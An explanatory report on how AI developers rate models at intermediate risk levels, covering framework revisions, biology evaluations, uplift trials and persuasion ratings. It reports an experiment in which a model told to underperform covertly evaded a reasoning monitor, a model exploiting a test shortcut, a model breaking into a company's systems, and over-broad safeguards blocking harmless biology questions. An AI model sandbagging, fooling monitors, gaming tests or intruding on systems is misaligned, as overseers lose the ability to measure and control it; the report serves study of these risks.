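# Safeguards for deploying AI models at intermediate risk levels: what developers must show and how outsiders can check it

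## What an intermediate risk level is

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new model before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. They then place the model on a scale of danger that they wrote themselves. A model at the bottom of the scale can be released much like any other software, while one at the top may have to stay inside the company, and its developer may have to stop training it. At the intermediate levels, a developer can justify release by arguing either that the danger is limited or that the protections around the model are good enough to contain it. Developers have used the same words for both arguments, although the two are very different.

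A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer uses *capability evaluations* to measure what it can do, for example by checking whether it can troubleshoot the laboratory steps involved in making a biological threat. A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that triggers a requirement for safeguards once a model has it. A *safeguard* is anything that stops, detects or limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or staff who close the accounts of people who keep trying. Because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, developers run capability evaluations, as far as they can, on an *unsafeguarded model*, a version without refusals or filters. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

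Suppose a model without safeguards can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, which is a serious capability. If the public version refuses such requests, and a filter catches most of the ones it fails to refuse, the residual risk may be small even though the model's underlying capability is unchanged.

### OpenAI's 2023 scale

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published one of the early scales, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. Under it, a model could score low, medium, high or critical in each of four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, roughly the ability to act and survive without human direction.

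In biology, the risk levels depended on whom the model could help and what it could help them do. A low-risk model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A medium-risk model gave meaningful help to experts trying to make a known threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such people already had the expertise. At the high level, the model could enable someone with an introductory undergraduate course to make a known threat, or an expert to develop a new one. At the critical level, it could enable anyone to make a known threat or an expert to develop a new agent in the deadliest and most transmissible class, or it could carry out the whole production process itself using laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, medium risk meant a large increase in attackers' productivity, and OpenAI suggested a factor of two. It described all these thresholds as speculative.

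Each category had two scores. The pre-mitigation score was for the model at its most dangerous (a mitigation is a safeguard). OpenAI would determine it by testing versions without any safeguards, including versions it had trained further for the particular misuse. It would determine the post-mitigation score by running the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards on.

OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and would continue developing only models that scored high or below. A model that scored high before mitigation could therefore be released once safeguards had brought its score down to medium, and OpenAI noted that restricting the model to trusted parties might achieve that.

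An example scenario in the same document shows the steps for persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model scores high. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, accepts the evidence. This blocks release and triggers security measures to prevent, for instance, foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model. The team proposes safeguards, and the company's leadership approves them. Further tests put the safeguarded model at medium, an outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI clears the model for release, although its pre-mitigation score is still high.

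### The 2025 revision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI explained in the change log that it had dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That explanation fits the 2023 rules, under which nothing happened when a model moved from low to medium. The security measures and the block on release both began at high, so "medium or below" meant only "not high". Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviewed the new text that April in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise found that only the High and Critical thresholds triggered responses in both versions.

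The lower labels still had some value. They showed outsiders roughly how risky a model was, and a move from Low to Medium was a warning that High might be next. With two levels, the labels don't distinguish between models below High.

The larger change was that, since 2025, High and Critical have referred to capability alone. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical means that a model introduces a new kind of route, with no ready precedent. Safeguards do not lower the rating, but OpenAI may release a High model once they "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk.

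OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, a practice it called "flawed". OpenAI did not explain the flaw in its change log, but it is probably that a model that refuses every question in a test will get a low score, which doesn't show how long a determined person would need to get around the refusals.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to risk after mitigation. The 2023 rules already allowed OpenAI to release a model with a high underlying capability, so on this point the 2025 revision mostly changed the label. The revision did remove a fixed target for safeguards. In 2023, safeguards in biology had to bring a model down to a described level, at which it helped only existing experts. The 2025 text sets no such level, and Stein-Perlman's review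 complained that OpenAI had not stated how much assurance it would require.

The thresholds moved as well. OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework, and it redrew the lines in biology and chemistry:

| What the model can do | 2023 rating | 2025 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Match textbooks and search engines | Low | None |
| Help existing experts make a known threat | Medium | None |
| Help people with basic training make a known threat | High | High |
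| Help an expert develop a new but weak threat | High | None stated |
| Help anyone, even without training, make a known threat | Critical | High, by implication |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process unaided | Critical | Critical |

In 2023, OpenAI's scale put help for complete beginners at the top level, where the company would have had to reduce the risk even to continue development. Such help now seems to fall under High, so a rating is hard to interpret without the date of the scale it comes from.

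### Three meanings of "intermediate"

A developer that describes a model's risk as medium or intermediate may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of an intermediate risk level is *limited capability*, where the model can do something of concern, but too little to need special safeguards. A medium score before mitigation meant this in 2023. Even if every refusal and filter failed, the model would be no more dangerous than its developer had already accepted.

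Another is a *safeguard-dependent capability*. Here the ability is serious, though short of the top of the scale, and release is acceptable only while the safeguards hold. OpenAI's High level has had this meaning since 2025, at least for biology and cybersecurity. (For AI self-improvement, High triggers only security controls.)

The word can also refer to a *net rating*, the score a model gets after its developer accounts for the safeguards. In the 2023 scheme, "medium after mitigation" was a net rating.

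Net ratings cause most of the difficulty, because they give the same label to models with limited capabilities and models that depend on safeguards. Suppose two models both score medium in biology after mitigation. One can help only experts, while the other can coach an undergraduate but refuses to. An outsider needs good capability evaluations to trust either rating. For the model that refuses, the outsider must also know how well the refusals stand up to attack and how quickly the developer notices misuse.

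Safeguard failures also affect the two models differently. If someone publishes a new *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help it should withhold, the expert-only model's risk changes little, but the other model may return to high risk the same day. Theft has the same effect, because a thief who has the model's files can remove its refusals. Readers could tell the two cases apart from the 2023 scorecard, which had a column for each score, but not from the final rating alone.

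A model's limited capability does not guarantee that it is safe. Users find better ways to prompt a model and connect it to better tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers also cannot keep relying on limited capability as models improve. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, and that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon, after which claims that a model is safe to release would increasingly depend on its safeguards.

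### The promise about the medium threshold

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote in a list of its safety practices that it would not release a new model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safety interventions had brought the post-mitigation score "back to 'Medium'".

The promise does not make sense if read literally. The medium threshold separates low risk from medium risk, so a model that crosses it is already at medium and does not need to be brought back to that level.

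OpenAI later repeated the promise on social media without the final clause. This version ruled out releasing any model past a medium threshold until the company had put sufficient safety interventions in place. It was coherent, but stricter than the framework it was meant to describe. Critics objected that the actual rules required nothing at the medium threshold, and that OpenAI could release a model just short of high with no mitigations. In cybersecurity, the promise would have led people to expect new safeguards once a model doubled an attacker's productivity, but the framework required none until a model reached high, meaning it could develop attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

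Other readers thought the meaning was clear enough. Since a model must score at most medium, they reasoned, "crosses" had to mean "goes above". The critics replied that OpenAI should have written that, and that this interpretation was too generous to the actual wording.

The critics were right about the wording, because the sentence switches from describing a capability ("crosses a threshold") to describing a net rating ("back to medium"). But the generous readers were probably right about the intended meaning. If the whole sentence is read as a limit on the net rating, it matches the 2023 rule, which lets capability rise above medium as long as the score after safeguards does not. OpenAI (2025) returned to that formulation in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

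OpenAI's conduct supports the same reading. It released GPT-4o in the same month as the promise, and its published scorecard rated the model medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories. Read literally, the promise required further interventions first, because GPT-4o had crossed a medium threshold. OpenAI treated the model as within the limit because it did not score above medium in any category.

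*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article on the 2023 framework, also misstated the rule. It said OpenAI would not release models that scored high or critical before mitigation, or medium or above after it. In fact, a high score before mitigation only delayed release, and the rule allowed the release of models that scored medium after mitigation.

### The middle levels in 2026

By 2026 the important line at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was a safeguard-dependent capability, although each company has its own name for it.

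OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, has three tiers. In biology, Tier 2 repeats the 2025 definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical. Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2, including minor help to experts. Most of what OpenAI called medium in 2023 is therefore now in the bottom tier, and all or most of the old high is in the middle tier. The new framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

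Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a lower threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. The previous update, which took effect in May, revised the novel-weapons threshold, according to Anthropic's version history. Earlier versions of the policy set the forerunner of the lower threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, which is close to OpenAI's Tier 2. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections at both thresholds, whatever its competitors do. ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for a graded set of protections.

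The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" separately for each area of risk, rather than rating models on one shared scale. Despite the name, a critical capability level in biology is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level.

In the table, *uplift* is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm, a *classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers, and a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

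| Middle level | Ability that puts a model there | What lies above | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2, biology and chemistry | Real help for people with a basic technical background in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Highly dangerous new agents, or production without human help | Residual risk within acceptable levels |
| OpenAI, Tier 2, cyber offence | Substantial uplift to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Unaided discovery and use of unknown flaws in many critical systems | Residual risk within acceptable levels |
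| Anthropic, lower chemical and biological threshold | Help with weapons of known kinds | Help with novel weapons | At least ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, access controls and security controls |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift (2025) | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No common higher rung | A safety case that the company judges adequate |

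On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's scale. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training and wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the plan as a rewrite.

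Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which was the company's first at that level and was made under the April 2025 framework. Each risk category is rated separately, so a model can be above the middle of the scale for cybersecurity and still in the middle for biology. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December 2026, which leaves the 2025 version, with its two levels, in force.

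## How a model is assigned to a level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a High rating in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document published with the model, gives the scores, cut-offs and reasoning behind the biological rating, so readers can follow that rating from start to finish.

### From threat model to rating

The process begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. For the High level in biology, OpenAI is concerned with terrorists who have a basic technical background, no government backing, and the aim of making a known biological agent. OpenAI hypothesizes that they mainly lack laboratory skill, including *tacit knowledge* (know-how that people pick up through practice and seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

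It would be unethical to test the threshold directly by asking novices to build a weapon, so OpenAI uses sets of questions about laboratory work as a proxy. Each set has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed in advance at which a model may have reached the level. The indicative thresholds for High are based on the scores of human experts.

| Test for the High level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
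|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting: 322 multiple-choice questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA: 108 open questions about errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge: 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: 156 open questions about unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column shows that Astra passed three of the four. OpenAI suspects that two of those three, the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may retire them.

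After the automated tests, the model goes through slower studies that OpenAI calls deep dives. Specialists may try to get dangerous help out of the model, outside organisations may test it, or researchers may run experiments in a real laboratory. The company's Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more deep dives. No formula converts the scores into a rating. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that it might change its mind after further laboratory studies.

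OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level, which cover biological design tasks such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra missed every threshold, scoring 0.40 on the protein task against a threshold of 0.60. These thresholds have a much weaker basis than the ones for High. Matching the score of a good virologist has a fairly clear meaning, but OpenAI based most of the Critical thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was difficult.

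Anthropic relies more on human judges. In September 2026, it asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, which a model reaches when it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists. Ratings like these assess that ability more directly than a quiz score does, but when three chemists disagree this widely, a panel of this size can give only a rough answer.

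### Testing without safeguards

Attackers may get past a model's refusals, so the rating has to reflect what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Developers call the work of bringing out this ability *elicitation*. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available *scaffolds*, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the company plans to publish the model's files, testers should also retrain the model, since an attacker could do the same.

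A model that fails a task might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or a larger budget, so OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A result is not a lower bound if the model found a shortcut, because the score is then too high. In one of OpenAI's older protein tests, since retired, a variable name contained the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from it that exactly one of the five candidates was correct.

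The version of a model that testers use may still refuse some requests. Anthropic found that even its "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had the safeguards removed, sometimes refused or underperformed. Testers use two methods to handle such refusals.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of the score and calls the result *refusal-corrected*. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 30%, its refusal-corrected score is 50%, and its score by OpenAI's method is 70%. SecureBio's method estimates what the model would have scored if it had answered every question, assuming the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. OpenAI's method gives the most it could have scored.

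That assumption becomes doubtful when a model refuses many questions. SecureBio reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4 had a very high corrected score on a test about human pathogens, but had refused over 90% of the questions. In testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio also saw some answers that opened with a refusal and then supplied part of the solution.

Correcting for refusals moved Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test above the 80% threshold. The raw score was 63.3%. Counting refusals as correct raises it to 90%, and leaving them out would raise it to about 86%.

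### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions in OpenAI's set come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. They developed it with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on practical problems from their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. To get credit, the model must pick every true statement and no false ones. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

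The questions are hard even for specialists. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own subfields that they had not helped to write or review. OpenAI's threshold of 31% is roughly the 80th-percentile score among these virologists.

Models passed that level some time ago. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published with the test, OpenAI's o3 scored at the 95th percentile of the experts. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from December, reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, which is nearly three times the expert average. The model did about as well on a second version of the test that SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain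 much of the score.

AI Frontiers argued that the VCT is a reasonable proxy for useful ability because its questions resemble the problems virologists face in the lab. It also criticized companies for setting their thresholds so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might count as "not concerning enough". The criticism fits OpenAI's threshold, which about four in five of the tested experts would not have reached, but it matters less now that the leading models score twice that threshold.

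However, a high VCT score doesn't measure how much the model would help a particular person. An expert has already noticed the problem in each question and described it in the right terms. A novice would have to do that alone, judge whether the model's answer made sense, and then carry it out by hand. Uplift also depends on what the novice could have done with a search engine, which a question set doesn't measure because it has no comparison group.

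### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices working with and without AI models in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

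Five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus used was harmless. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots, but no scientific instruction. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting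 a doubling of the odds.

The other measures mostly favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The clearest difference between the groups' success rates was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to estimate precisely how much.

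This effect is modest given that o3, one of the models the AI group could use, outscored almost all the virologists on the VCT. The models often proposed wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

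All these models are now old. Participants mostly used o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and related models, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026.

### Why planning trials show larger effects

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The groups were small. In a similar trial of an earlier model, which Anthropic had described that March, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

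Newer trials on paper or on screen have also found that AI helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it, although they did worse than the models alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists, Anthropic recorded average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. Again, none of the plans was fully workable.

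In the most recent exercise, which had no comparison group, Anthropic paired each of five PhD-level biologists with an AI specialist and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

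These results differ from the laboratory trial's largely because they measure something else. Graders give a written plan credit for each correct part, even if it contains an error that would make the whole attempt fail in a laboratory. Writing is also what chatbots do best, so their help goes almost directly into the graded document, while in a laboratory a beginner has to carry it out. The figures barely conflict, since Anthropic's 2025 ratio of about 2.5 lies just inside the interval that Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task.

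The laboratory evidence is more relevant to a threshold that concerns actually making a weapon, but it is slow to produce. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then developers were selling newer models. A company that has to rate a model before release will usually rely on question sets, expert opinion and planning exercises.

### The argument from inability

If a model cannot help an attacker enough to matter, its safeguards need not carry the weight. This *argument from inability* supported OpenAI's releases until 2025, and developers still use it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, while noting some uncertainty. The companies also rely on it at the top of the scale, when they conclude that a model in the middle has not reached the level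 above. It has four premises:

1. The testers got about as much out of the model as an attacker could.
2. The attacker cannot supply what the model lacks.
3. The model will not become more useful after release.
4. The model did its best in the tests.

Attackers may have more time and money than testers, which would weaken the claim about testers. In one novel-weapons test, on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. A serious group could spend far more. Developers could address this by publishing how the score changes as the budget grows. If it levels off early, weak elicitation is less of a worry.

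The main thing an attacker can supply is hands-on skill. The low completion rates in the laboratory trial suggest that beginners lack it and that 2025 models could not make up for it. But Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and a real attacker might have years. They had also expected cell culture to be difficult, because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The need for tacit skill seems to be a real barrier at some steps and a weak one at others, and experts were not good at predicting which.

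Better prompts and tools can also make a model more useful after release. Hong and colleagues give the example of Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that makes fewer errors in sequence analysis, which the chatbots in their study did badly. OpenAI's framework requires the company to reassess a model when it significantly changes how the model is available, for example by letting users retrain it, but not when other people build tools for it.

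A low test score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried to do well. Deliberately underperforming in a test is called *sandbagging*, and OpenAI checked whether it could catch Astra doing this. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the biology tests. But a low score from a model like Astra is weaker evidence of inability than it would have been a year earlier.

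These objections matter more the closer a model is to a threshold. If a model is far below, a better prompt or a bigger budget is unlikely to raise its score enough to cross, but either could be enough if the model is close. In a Critical-level test on predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary. With a margin that small, the argument from inability is weak unless other evidence supports it.

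### When a developer cannot rule out the higher level

When the evidence doesn't settle which level a model belongs at, OpenAI and Anthropic have often assumed the higher one. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". It used the same reasoning in cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, for known weapons, and that it "conservatively" assumes the model does.

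The rule protects against releasing a dangerous model because weak tests missed the danger. It also addresses the risk that safeguards will come too late. AI Frontiers pointed out that good filters can take months to build, since developers have to decide what to block, collect examples, and train and test the filters. A company that waited for proof of danger would be selling the model without adequate protection in the meantime. Laboratory trials take so long that the proof might arrive only after the model was obsolete.

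The inconvenience of conservative safeguards falls mainly on legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively when it released the model in June. On some topics, a weaker model answers instead. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and on average they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users and topics, so the rate among biologists may be much higher. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model.

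Developers have been less willing to assume the worse case about novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the test were "cannot rule it out", Mythos 5 might well have received the higher rating. Anthropic kept the lower rating but restricted access to some advanced biology abilities, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. An article on the news site gentic.news argued that such thresholds are biased towards "not crossed" because the evidence needed to show a crossing is hard to get, and it proposed intermediate warning levels. The extra restrictions probably matter more to users than the label, but the label alone doesn't show how close Anthropic thought the decision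 was.

Assuming the worse case also makes the rating less informative. Once most leading models are rated High by default, the label no longer distinguishes a model that could barely help a student from one that could coach the student through every step. The developer has less reason to find out which kind of model it has. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. That is sensible if the protections work, but outsiders then know less about what would happen if they failed.

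## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is harder to rate than biological risk because almost everyone wants to prevent biological harm, while most persuasion is lawful and some of it does good. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of severe risks.

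### What a rating could cover

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example with false urgency or misrepresented facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide. An *influence operation* is a coordinated campaign to shift public opinion, usually one that hides who is behind it. Even true, well-argued posts can form an influence operation if thousands of them come from invented people.

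Suppose a resident asks a chatbot for a letter opposing the closure of a local clinic, signs it, and sends it to a newspaper. That is lawful and harmless, however persuasive the letter is. Now suppose a political consultant asks for 5,000 such letters, each in the voice of a different resident, and posts them from fake accounts. Any one of them could be identical to the first resident's letter. The harm comes from the volume, the false names and the coordination, which no one can see by reading a single letter.

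A capability evaluation can measure how persuasive a model is and, with more difficulty, how manipulative it is. Whether someone is running an influence operation depends on what they do with the text the model produces. Developers have made different choices about which of these to rate.

### OpenAI's persuasion ratings

The 2023 framework rated persuasion in general. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes much human effort, and that a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently written that he expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion "well before" general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

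| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI was worried about |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The equivalent of a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
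| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | Control of nation states, extraction of secrets |

Researchers can test whether a model poses medium risk by comparing it with ordinary writers. It was never clear what evidence would show high risk, because researchers can't recruit a sample of country-wide change agents to compare it with.

OpenAI used the scale on GPT-4o in 2024. The text test compared the effects of the model's articles and chatbots on people's political opinions with those of articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), that put the model marginally over the line the company had set in advance between low and medium. Professional writing is a harder standard than the "typical" writing in the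 definition of medium, so three wins out of twelve may be stronger evidence than it sounds.

The voice test had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states where the Senate race was not close. A conversation with the model moved their party preferences by 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for a conversation with a person. Recorded clips moved them by 6.08% when the model spoke and 7.82% when a person did. A week later, the effect of the model's conversations had fallen to 0.82%, and the effect of its clips was slightly below zero. The effects of the human conversations and clips had mostly worn off too. OpenAI rated the voice mode low risk. A model's overall rating was that of its highest-risk category, so text persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

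OpenAI also rated o1, a reasoning model released later in 2024, as medium risk for persuasion. One of its tests compared the models' arguments with those of users on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. GPT-3.5 ranked at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th, and o1 in the high 80s, as Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at the 95th percentile, so a model could go from average to better than most people on the forum without leaving the medium level.

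### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and did not keep it even as a "research category", the company's label for dangers it studies but does not yet track.

OpenAI gave three main reasons for not tracking persuasion. First, its rules already banned using its products to manipulate political views, and it would keep investigating misuse, including influence operations. Second, it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it pointed to its work on C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and on state laws about labelling AI content. Third, persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

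OpenAI didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion failed. Severity is a more likely reason than "net new". The framework defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election might not count, however serious it was. Persuasion probably did qualify as "net new", because OpenAI's definition includes outcomes that nobody could previously achieve at the same scale or cost, and cheap mass persuasion is likely one of them.

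In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that only the last criterion gave a technical ground for excluding persuasion, because harm from persuasion builds up slowly and people can in principle correct it. He objected that the model might persuade people not to correct the harm. He also doubted that any response by society could deal with a model at the old critical level, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything, including believing that it was not dangerous.

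Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, replied that the danger depends on the audience and could be far greater for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models were getting close to posing them. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, and that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and a vaguer danger than a biological attack.

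The ChangeMyView results fit Bogen's description, since o1 had come fairly close to the superhuman mark a few months earlier. After the removal, OpenAI no longer had to test each new model for persuasion and publish the score, so outsiders lost that measurement. The removal didn't lift any restriction in force, because a medium rating had never required safeguards.

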